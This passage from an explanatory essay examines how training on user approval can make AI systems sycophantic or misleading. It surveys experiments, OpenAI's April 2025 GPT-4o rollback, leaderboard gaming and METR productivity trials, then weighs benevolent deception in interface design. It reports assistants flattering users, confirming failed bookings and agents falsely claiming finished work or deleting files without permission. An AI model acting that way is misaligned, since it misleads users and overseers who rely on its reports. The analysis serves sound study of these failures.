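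This is a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest difference possible over an unlimited future. If γ is 0.9, fifty steps of hindsight leave out at most 0.5% of that difference. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future matters much more, they can leave out up to 60%. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first evening, but the effects of career advice may take years to appear, and simulating them is much harder than looking up a product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

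A rater can also learn the outcome and not change her mind about the advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who read replies endorsing their side of a dispute became more convinced that they were in the right. If such a person later loses a friend over the dispute, she may blame the friend and still rate the advice highly.

### Simulated raters and small models

These experiments differ in where the reward came from and in whether real people judged the results.

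| Experiment | Reward in training | People who judged the results | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Reward models based on human judgements | 35 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two easy tests | 10 | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion |
| Chandna and colleagues, reading | Reward model based on human votes | None | Llama 3.1 |
| Williams and colleagues | AI playing the user | None | Llama 3, 8 billion; Gemma 2, up to 27 billion |
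| Liang and colleagues | AI playing the customer | 200 | Llama 2, 7 billion; Llama 3, 8 billion |

(Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

None of the experiments in the table collected new ratings from real people as the model changed, which could exaggerate the danger. For example, the simulated users who booked tickets never went to the theatre, so they couldn't learn to distrust the assistant, give it a thumbs-down the next time or stop using it.

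How well an AI can stand in for a person depends on the task. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with real people in ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 people. The AI preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and 95% of its decisions about what to buy matched people's. But these customers had one clear requirement, and it is much harder to know whether an AI told to be gullible reacts like a vulnerable person.

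Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, because of the cost and the ethical problems. They aimed to show that such behaviour can arise in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. They argued that Wen and colleagues' human study made their own results more credible, since misleading an unknown rater should be harder than misleading a user. The later critique, which Carroll helped write, weakens that support, at least for the reading task.

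Williams and colleagues also trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and problematic behaviour increased in all of them. The largest has 27 billion parameters, which is still small for a commercial model in 2026, and the results don't show clearly how a more capable model would behave differently. A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, so it may more often earn approval by being right, as Llama 3.1 did once it had the full stories. It can probably also write better arguments for its mistakes. The booking scenario can't separate these effects, because the tool always failed, so even the most capable assistant couldn't have booked a ticket.

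## Observations of deployed assistants and agents

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to it in April 2025. Deployed systems provide evidence about real users at that scale, but this evidence is harder to interpret than results from the training experiments because developers usually change several things at once and outsiders can't repeat the training.

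### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every conversation). On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

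In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said the episode happened after it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May was more cautious about the cause. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Another change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

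OpenAI knows what it put into the update, so there is little doubt that it added the reward, but the reward's effect is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

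An invented example shows how adding a new signal could make training favour flattery even if the old one has no fault. Say the main reward gives an honest answer 7 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data give them 7 and 9. The honest answer scores higher as long as the thumbs data make up less than a third of the total. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 7.2 to the honest one's 7, so training would favour flattery.

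The rollback can't show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would have been a better test, but OpenAI reported no such comparison. It is also unclear how new the signal was. In its first account, OpenAI said it already used thumbs data to teach its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised to read in the second account that the update had apparently introduced the data as a reward, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Both accounts can be true if earlier models learned from the data in some other way.

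Tests before launch had mostly looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, showed no cause for concern, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

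The A/B test was a poor check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the ratings were also part of the training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish known limitations with each update. Its written rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had also said in its first account that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment, this measure would miss any harm that users never discover.

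Approval training is the most plausible explanation for the episode. The model changed in the way one would expect from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, soon after OpenAI gave those ratings more influence. But the evidence comes from one company's reconstruction of one event.

### Style on a voting leaderboard

Companies also compete for approval in public. The website Chatbot Arena, which became LMArena and is now called Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes between pairs of answers. In August 2024 the site's operators tried to work out how much of a model's score came from its style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

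P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The length difference z is the number of extra tokens in A's answer divided by the total for both answers. By this measure, an answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500 (z = 0.02), but an answer of 40 tokens is much longer than one of 20 (z = 0.33). If γ were 1 and the models were equally strong, but A's answer was three times as long as B's, z would be 0.5 and A would win 62% of the votes. Under the ordinary formula, those extra wins would raise A's estimated strength.

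Li and his co-authors adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and their method can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. A preference for style isn't necessarily a mistake either, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to use.

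In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model. The announcement, reproduced by Willison (2025), gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

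LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Digital Watch noted that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style. AI News reported that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat the public version when LMArena tested it.

Meta said it had optimized the experimental version of Maverick for "conversationality", so deliberate tuning for approval explains its score well. The votes don't show whether the answers were less accurate, and voters may have just enjoyed them more. People who chose Maverick for its rank had a clearer complaint, because they got a different model from the one voters had liked.

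A company can also improve its rank without making any model more pleasing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies privately tested models on the Arena without public disclosure and chose which scores to report. For example, a company might test ten equally good versions of a model and publish only the best score. If chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average.

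### Rankings in 2026

Arena's leaderboard dataset now includes text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Adjusting for loading time seems sensible given the French experiment, in which the same words got far fewer votes when they appeared all at once.

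New ways of collecting votes can introduce new biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, partly by what users do, such as whether they download the files or express disapproval. These measures avoid some of the problems with votes but have their own. Until September, the "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Arena's *Product Changelog*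 records that in July the site also introduced rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. These rankings presumably reflect whatever the users rewarded.

### False claims and guesses

Arena addressed accuracy more directly in July 2026 by adding an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena sampled about 130,000 comparisons from its text ranking and 40,000 from its search ranking. Software divided the answers into claims and kept those that a web search could settle. Search agents then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Text answers contained five such claims on average, and 87% were true, which leaves about two false claims for every three answers.

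Models that voters liked were only slightly more accurate than the others, and Arena called popularity and accuracy "largely orthogonal" (nearly unrelated). Most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy scores come from AI fact-checkers, which also make mistakes, although Arena calibrated them against verified examples. The method checks for errors directly, whereas style control penalizes a long answer even when the extra length is useful.

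Some of the false claims are probably guesses. A model that lacks a fact can disclose that or write something plausible, and these choices score very differently on Arena's two measures. On accuracy, an answer without checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one. But voters tend to dislike uninformative answers, and a long answer full of factual claims may win their vote even if some are wrong.

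Training on votes could therefore encourage guessing, but guessing is only indirect evidence of such training, because tests with known answers can create the same incentive. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.4 points. A model trained only on the first kind of test could learn to guess without anyone rating its answers.

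A false claim may also be an error, if the model's training gave it the wrong fact or a poor estimate of its own reliability. To measure guessing separately, researchers would have to find questions that a model can't answer and count how often it answers anyway. Arena's accuracy scores don't separate guesses from errors, but they do vary a good deal between models from the same company. For example, the Grok 4.1 models were much less accurate than an earlier Grok 4, and later versions improved again. Particular training choices seem to matter, but the scores don't identify which ones.

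### Thumbs-up for distorted beliefs

A false belief about one's partner or one's own importance may be harder to check than a false date. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because the transcripts seldom showed what happened afterwards. The most common severe cases involved potential for false beliefs, and they appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

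The researchers then examined over 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This pattern held for all three kinds and was consistent across subjects.

Ratings differed more when a conversation contained signs of actual harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but ratings were much lower than average when the AI had apparently distorted someone's moral judgement or actions. This is partly because the signs researchers used to identify harm often included regret. For instance, some users sent a message Claude had drafted and later told it "it wasn't me". Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to regret it yet, so feedback after the event can reveal a bad message much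 more easily than a false belief.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. People who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't. The figures show that users often approve of such conversations, but they don't show that the distortion is the reason.

These observations also don't show that training on approval caused Claude's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answers. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, although the raw thumbs data had shown a preference for them.

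Users' requests explain part of the pattern. People often asked Claude for verdicts on their relationships or for messages to send, and then accepted what it wrote. When Claude encouraged false beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user and rarely by inventing something. This fits a model that goes along with what people ask for, whether it learned to do so from ratings or from other training.

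Such conversations became more common in the feedback data during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not attribute the rise to the new models, because users were also disclosing more personal difficulties and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge a tool that has given them no false information. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for the research organisation METR with 16 programmers, working on software projects they had known for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models.

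| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken programmers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the change in completion time is wide, from +2% to +39%, but even a 2% increase is far from the roughly 20% decrease the programmers perceived.

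The measured times came from the programmers' own records of how long they had spent on each task. Their error was apparently less in these times than in comparing work with AI to work without it. Nobody did the same task both ways, so they had to imagine how long the other way would have taken. They could not check that guess as a bank customer can check her estimate of a wait against a clock.

Becker and colleagues also watched recordings of the programmers' screens. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. Some said AI made the work less effortful. If they took ease as a sign of speed, the tool improved their experience, as the bank's newsboard did, but also gave them a false belief about their speed. The researchers found no clear evidence on whether programmers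 were trading speed for ease.

The best explanation of this gap is that users misjudge whether the tool saves them time. This misjudgement doesn't require flattery, hidden errors or training on approval, and it would exist even if every sentence from the AI were true. It still matters for training on approval, because a programmer who gives a thumbs-up for saving time may be rewarding a tool that slowed her down.

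The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no change. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

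Self-reports remained much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, though the two studies covered different people and tasks. Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, for the value of their work. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extras, such as a dashboard they don't much need and would never have built by hand. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

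Using AI may also create more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster. A programmer may be right that she finishes her own part sooner, while her colleagues spend longer checking it.

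### Agents that report unfinished work as done

As agents take on longer tasks, users rely more on the agents' own reports of their work. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users. It tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". Newer generations did better, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

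*Agents of Chaos* describes similar failures in more detail. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task although the state of the system contradicted the report. Some of the researchers were deliberately trying to make the agents fail, so these cases show that false reports happen in working systems, but they don't show how often ordinary users get them.

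Calling an agent's report "deceptive" describes its effect better than its cause. If an agent writes that "all tests pass" when the program is broken, it may have seen the tests fail and reported success anyway. It may also have never run the tests, or misread a long log. Or it may have run the three tests the user asked for and reported the result accurately, but the user took "all" to mean every test in the project. A record of the agent's commands can usually distinguish these cases, but the final message alone can't.

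The observations from Arena and *Agents of Chaos* come from systems that were already trained, so they can't show what in training made the behaviour likely. Training on approval is one possible cause, since the small booking assistant learned from simulated ratings to confirm bookings that had failed. Test-based rewards are another, if the test relies on an AI judge that treats the agent's message as evidence of the work. To separate these causes, developers would have to train copies of the same agent with different rewards and compare their reports.

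An agent has less to gain from a false report when judges check the work themselves. In November 2026, Arena described a method in which AI agents evaluate an application by using it. Reinforcement learning with a reward based only on these interactions improved results by 50 Arena points, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 57% of votes against a previously equal opponent.

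## When managing perceptions is harmless and when it deceives

The booking assistant that learned to confirm failed bookings misled its users. Whether it deceived them depends on the definition of deception, and definitions differ mainly over the role of intention. This rarely matters in a restaurant, because a guest can ask the host why he quoted thirty-five minutes. It matters more for a trained system, because people dispute whether it has intentions.

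### Deception with and without intention

Philosophers usually define deception as intentional. Under a common definition, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing her to believe something that he knows or believes to be false. A host who expects a table in twenty minutes but tells a guest thirty-five, hoping to please her when it is ready early, deceives her under this definition if she believes him. A host who says thirty-five minutes because he misread the booking screen misleads her only by accident.

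To apply this to a language model, we have to decide what would count as its beliefs and intentions. One practical approach is to check whether its messages depend on what the user can find out. Suppose the booking assistant reports errors to users who can see the booking tool's reply but claims success to users who can't. Its messages then vary with what the user is likely to believe, much as a liar's would. If it claims success to both groups, the behavior looks more like a habit that good ratings have reinforced. A philosopher who thinks intentions require consciousness could accept either result and still deny that the assistant intended anything.

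The people who build a system certainly have intentions. A designer who draws a fake progress bar wants customers to think it tracks real progress. Developers may not have wanted or foreseen flattery that emerges from training, but if they learn that a reward produces misleading answers and keep using it, they can no longer call the result an accident. If deception depends on intent, the same flattering message could then become something close to deception, even though its effect on users hasn't changed.

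Park and colleagues, in *AI deception* (2024), define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". They list sycophancy among the techniques AI systems have learned. The booking assistant fits their definition, whatever is true of its mind, because its false confirmations were regular and earned better ratings. The definition fits ordinary speech less well, since someone who lies once has deceived people, but not systematically.

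The part about outcomes is also loose. Language models first learn to predict text, which is an outcome other than the truth, so a model that repeats a popular myth because it is common in its training text could count as a deceiver. The definition is more useful if the false belief has to help bring about the outcome. It would then still cover an assistant that gets a higher rating because a user falsely believes she has tickets. It would exclude the model that repeats the myth, because a reader's belief in the myth did nothing to make the text easier to predict. Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation comes close to this, since it requires both overestimation and approval to rise.

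*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a dark pattern, a web design that tricks or pressures people into something, to conversations with language models. Its definition also doesn't require intent. It covers "manipulative or deceptive" strategies that steer users towards beliefs or decisions they might not otherwise adopt. Good advice can also change what people believe or decide, so applying the definition requires already knowing what counts as manipulative or deceptive. The paper doesn't attribute intent to the model, and places the deceptive quality in the choices people made when designing and training it.

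For trained systems, definitions of deception based on effects are the better starting point, because researchers can measure false beliefs much more easily than intentions. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame and for predicting what a system will do next. An agent that changes what it says depending on what the user can check is more worrying than one that always prints the same wrong message.

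### The case for benevolent deception

*Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) argued that researchers had concentrated on malicious deception and neglected deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Eytan Adar, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, became interested in the subject through the telephone exchanges of the 1960s. *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, in Pacific Standard, recounts that these exchanges occasionally misdirected a call, and that engineers let the caller reach the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again.

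The three researchers analysed such cases in terms of motive, means and opportunity, a framework from criminology. Tan and colleagues later applied it to chatbot delays. The designer's motive might be to help users reflect, the means are control over what the system visibly does, and the opportunity arises because users can't check how long the processing took. The framework helps explain when deception is likely, but not when it is justified. RLHF can supply rough equivalents of motive, means and opportunity even if no designer intends to deceive. The reward for approval replaces the motive, the language model's choice of words provides the means, and the rater's limited view provides the opportunity.

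In *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars*, a 2017 article for The Atlantic, the journalist Kaveh Waddell reports three rules that Adar suggested to him for justifying a deception: designers should prefer honest solutions, the deception should measurably improve the product, and users should prefer the deceptive version if asked.

A physical therapy robot probably makes the best case for deceiving a user. VICE's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me* describes a patient who moved an arm 10 degrees yesterday and again today. The robot reports 9. The patient knows that 10 is possible, tries harder and reaches 11. Encouragement alone might not work, because a mistaken belief about what the arm can do is holding the patient back. The false reading serves the patient's goal, and the robot's maker gains only by helping the patient.

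Few products are so clear-cut, and designers usually judge their own products. Waddell points out that most designers can't ask users whether they would like to be tricked. Adar designed a game in which two players negotiated a price, and software compared their encrypted bids almost instantly. The speed disappointed players, so he added an animation that filled the screen with asterisks. Players seemed more delighted and perhaps more confident, but the researchers never tested this. Adar's own later rule would have required them to measure the improvement.

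The other difficulty is that the patient may discover the deception. A patient who learns that the robot lowered one reading by a degree has reason to doubt all the others, including the accurate ones. Adar told VICE that transparency and honesty are generally the best option. He defends exceptions but thinks designers should have to justify them, so his position is closer to his critics' than the phrase "benevolent deception" suggests.

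### Honest design and TurboTax

The German industrial designer Dieter Rams set out ten principles of good design in the 1970s, including "Good design is honest". Shelley (2017), in *Is honesty always the best policy in design?*, quotes his explanation that an honest product doesn't seem more innovative, powerful or valuable than it is, and doesn't manipulate people with promises it can't keep. Rams thought designers should put users' priorities before their own. He regarded dishonesty as a shortcut that gets people to accept a product without the hard work of making it good. A hotel manager might be tempted to take a similar shortcut by putting up a false sign, which costs less than a faster lift.

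One objection is that every interface hides or simplifies something. Files aren't really in folders, and nobody could use a computer that displayed everything it was doing. But these simplifications seldom lead anyone to a wrong decision. Someone who drags a document to the bin expects it to disappear from the folder, and it does. The bin could mislead her when she sells the computer, because she may think that emptying it has erased her files beyond recovery. Rams's principle is easier to defend if it applies to beliefs that people act on, rather than to every difference between what an interface shows and how the machine works.

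TurboTax, a program for preparing American tax returns, is a harder case. While doing his taxes, Waddell watched an animation in which a virtual form lit up line by line, with a message that the program was looking over every detail. He and a colleague read the website's source code and found that the animation was the same for every user, always took the same time and didn't appear to communicate with the company's servers after it started. At least one other page, which showed three progress bars for a search for "every possible tax break", worked the same way.

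A spokesman for Intuit, which makes TurboTax, told Waddell that completing a tax return is stressful, and that the company used animation and other design elements to reassure customers that their returns were accurate and that they were getting all the money they deserved. Waddell also saw a commercial motive, since the program asks many customers for a fee at the end, and visible effort may make $50 or $100 easier to pay. He noted that Intuit regularly lobbied against simplifying the tax code, a change that would make its help less valuable.

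Shelley thinks the animation could pass Rams's principle as worded. If TurboTax really does consider every deduction, the animation doesn't exaggerate what the product achieves. But the animation seems to conflict with Rams's reason for the principle, because it may put the company's interest in looking hard-working before the customer's interest in finishing.

### Performative deliberation

Tan and colleagues warned against "performative deliberation", which they define as timing that simulates effort and makes users think a system reasons more or is more competent than it is. They attribute the idea to the taxonomy by Shi and colleagues. None of its eleven categories has that name, but one called "opaque reasoning processes" includes misleading justifications.

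The technology writer Mike Elgan thought the researchers were too willing to mislead people. In *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, Elgan (2026) called their suggestion to adjust delays to the task unethical. In his view, participants who interpreted a delay as thinking were mistaken, and the right response was to correct them. He accepted that designers have long used animated progress bars, but argued that nobody thinks a progress bar has thoughts or feelings, whereas many people increasingly believe chatbots do, and companies can profit from the resulting emotional attachment.

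The criticism is partly fair. Tan and colleagues suggested that developers might deliberately slow answers down, but they also wanted designers to explain the delay or let users control it. Their suggestion to reassure people during a pause with a label such as "analyzing your request…" is less consistent with that openness. The label is false if the computer has finished and is only waiting, whereas a pause without a label leaves the user to draw her own conclusion.

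A better defence of deliberate pauses is that they can help the user. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which modest delays made people less likely to accept automated advice uncritically. But this benefit comes from the user's own thinking, so she doesn't need to believe the machine is thinking too. A learning program could say that it is holding back the answer and ask what she expects the answer to include. Tan and colleagues propose asking a similar question during the pause.

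Some models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this often makes them more accurate, so a longer wait can be a clue that an answer is better. Staged delays also make that clue less reliable for everyone.

John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes about the ethics of robots, distinguishes between a robot giving false signals about the outside world, showing signs of an inner state it may not have, and concealing capacities it does have. He considers concealment the most worrying and compares it to betrayal, but he argues that signs of an inner state are not best understood as deception. This argument might excuse a chatbot that sounds sympathetic, since it is hard to establish what sympathy in a machine would be. It does little to excuse a delay staged to look like thought, because whether the computer was still working is a plain fact.

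Words on the screen can convey more precise claims than a pause can. On his blog, Max Glenister describes how current AI tools display status messages during waits when they have nothing to measure. Some are obviously playful, such as "Disobeying", which OpenAI's coding tool Codex may display. Google's Gemini instead displays messages written for the particular request, such as "Analysing Feedback Requirements". Few people would take "Disobeying" literally, but Gemini's message is a claim about work in progress, and the user usually can't check it.

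### Six questions

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any attempt to manage perceptions:

1. Does it create a false belief?
2. Does a decision depend on that belief?
3. Would the person object on learning of it?
4. Is an honest alternative available?
5. Who benefits?
6. Does it hide a fault from someone who could fix it?

The answers shouldn't be added up, because the questions test for different things. A practice that creates no false belief isn't deceptive, though it may be neglectful or unfair. A false belief is harmless if it affects no decision and nobody would mind it. If people rely on the belief and would object to the method, the practice is deceptive in the sense that matters, even if its designer meant well. Asking whether an honest alternative exists and how the benefits are divided is most useful in cases between these two.

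We have to specify a belief before we can judge whether it is false. On the night of the 2016 American presidential election, The New York Times displayed its forecast on dials with needles that constantly quivered. According to Waddell, some readers were furious to find in the page's code that the movement was random. Gregor Aisch, one of the designers, replied that the needles moved only within the forecast's margin of error at each moment. The movement could mislead readers who took each twitch for new results, but it could also help readers see that the forecast was uncertain.

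A simple way to find out whether people would object to a method is to imagine announcing it. If a hotel announced that it had put up a mirror because the lift is slow, guests would be amused and could still use the mirror. But a sign that understates the waiting time would stop working if people knew the time shown was too short. A method that stops working once people know about it probably depends on a false belief. Consent can make such a method more acceptable. Adar discussed with VICE a map program that tells habitually late people to leave earlier than necessary. He thought it questionable for a company to decide that someone should be punctual, but less so if that person had asked for the help.

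Whether a fault is hidden is a separate question, because the person misled may lose very little. In the 1960s, callers who thought they had misdialled lost only a few seconds by redialling, but they had no reason to report a faulty exchange. This is especially important in RLHF, where developers learn about faults partly from ratings. A misled hotel guest may make one bad decision, but a misled rater's mistake can affect other people because her ratings help train the system.

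The table applies the questions to seven cases, ordered from most to least innocent. Several entries are judgements, because nobody has asked the people concerned.

| Case | False belief? | Decision at stake | Would people object? | Honest alternative | Who benefits | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror by the lift | Unlikely | None | Unlikely | Already honest | Guests and hotel | The slow lift, if owners see only complaints |
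| Longer walk to the bags | Possible | Seldom any | Some would | Explain the route | Most passengers and the airport | Slow bags, if managers see only complaints |
| Padded quote | Yes | Stay or leave | Guests who left would | Give a range | Restaurant and guests who stay | Little |
| TurboTax's animation | Yes, about when the work happens | Perhaps whether to pay | Some would | List the completed checks | Anxious customers and Intuit | Possibly a failed check |
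| Deliberate chatbot delay | For some people | How far to trust the answer | Many probably would | Label the pause or make it optional | Mainly the developer | A shallow answer |
| Flattering advice | Often | Whether to apologise, resign or invest | Often, if it goes wrong | Tactful criticism | The user's mood and the developer's ratings | The user's mistake and the model's |
| False booking confirmation | Yes | Whether to turn up | Almost everyone | Report the error | Nobody for long | The failed booking |

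The mirror and the longer walk mostly change the experience of waiting. Their main risk is that the people in charge may stop trying to shorten the wait once complaints fall. By contrast, the false booking confirmation fails every question. The assistant could have reported the error, and the user would still have had time to make other plans.

### Padded quotes

A restaurant can defend quoting the longer end of its estimated range, because waits vary and underestimating one usually does more harm than overestimating it. A guest with theatre tickets who is told twenty minutes and waits thirty-five may miss the first act, but she loses nothing if she is told thirty-five and sits down after twenty. The longer quote protects her, and she would probably approve if the host explained it.

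But padding can also send away a guest who would have accepted the real wait. A host who expects twenty minutes but quotes a longer wait has withheld the figure that guest needed. The same objection applies to amusement park signs that overestimate the wait, which Pacific Standard mentions as an arguably benevolent deception. Visitors who join the queue are pleasantly surprised, but others give up a ride they would gladly have waited for.

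The restaurant loses almost nothing by being honest. The host can say, "Probably twenty minutes, but it could be thirty-five," which warns the theatre-goer and lets the other guest decide whether to risk the wait. A padded quote is therefore acceptable when the host states it as an upper limit, but mildly deceptive when it is given as an estimate. Honesty does remove some of the pleasant surprise of being seated early, but that surprise depended on the guest believing the wrong number.

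### Animations that measure nothing

The best argument for TurboTax's animation is that customers may be right to believe the program has checked their returns. That is what they want to know, and if the program has checked them, exactly when it did so hardly matters. Someone who distrusts an instant result might worry needlessly or pay an accountant to repeat the work. The animation would then bring her confidence closer to what the program's reliability justifies.

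However, the animation appears shortly before some customers decide whether to pay, and it presents finished work as work in progress. It would be just as reassuring if the checks were poor. The program could instead list what it had already checked and show any warnings. Some evidence suggests that such a list would keep part of the benefit. In Buell and Norton's flight experiment, showing a list of sites before instant results produced more than half of the visible search's gain in perceived value, although the differences were small and a tax return is a more worrying purchase than a flight search. Because this honest alternative is available, the animation is hard to justify under Adar's own rules.

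Some false progress bars are easier to excuse. Cloud Four's *Truth, Lies and Progress Bars* describes a team whose software performed an operation that was hard to time in advance because it might take much longer for some users than for others. The team feared that a plain spinner would make people think the process had stalled, so they used a bar that advanced by a set amount and then by a fraction of the previous step each time. With made-up steps of 40%, 20%, 10% and so on, the bar would creep towards 80% and never reach it. When the operation finished, the bar jumped to 100%.

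This bar's movement was staged, but it finished only when the job did, so nobody would leave thinking an unfinished job was done. Gustafson, in *Lies, Damn Lies, and JavaScript*, describes a worse design, a bar that ran entirely on timers and kept going after the user had lost her connection. She might wait for something that would never arrive, or believe that it had already arrived. Gustafson argues that designers no longer have any reason to fake progress, because a browser and a server can now easily stay in contact. That is convincing for an upload, where software can count what has arrived, but less so for an operation whose length nobody can predict. Even then, the designer could write "This can take several minutes" and show that the connection is still working.

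TurboTax's animation is more like the timer. It apparently didn't communicate with the servers while it played, so it could presumably have reached its reassuring end even if a check had failed, unless another part of the program interrupted it.

A deliberate chatbot delay is harder to defend than either. The tax program had presumably done the checks, but a chatbot may do no work during an extra nine seconds. A user who mistakes the delay for deliberation could trust a weak answer more. Tan and colleagues expect novices to be most at risk, because experts remain more sceptical. The pause is defensible if the user knows what it is for and can switch it off. If its only purpose is to make the answer seem more thoughtful, it is a small deception, and repeating it across millions of conversations would mislead people about how to judge AI.

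### Flattery and tact

Even flattering advice can have value. Someone who has just lost her job may want encouragement rather than an assessment of her career. If she asks for encouragement and knows that she is getting it, it need not mislead her.

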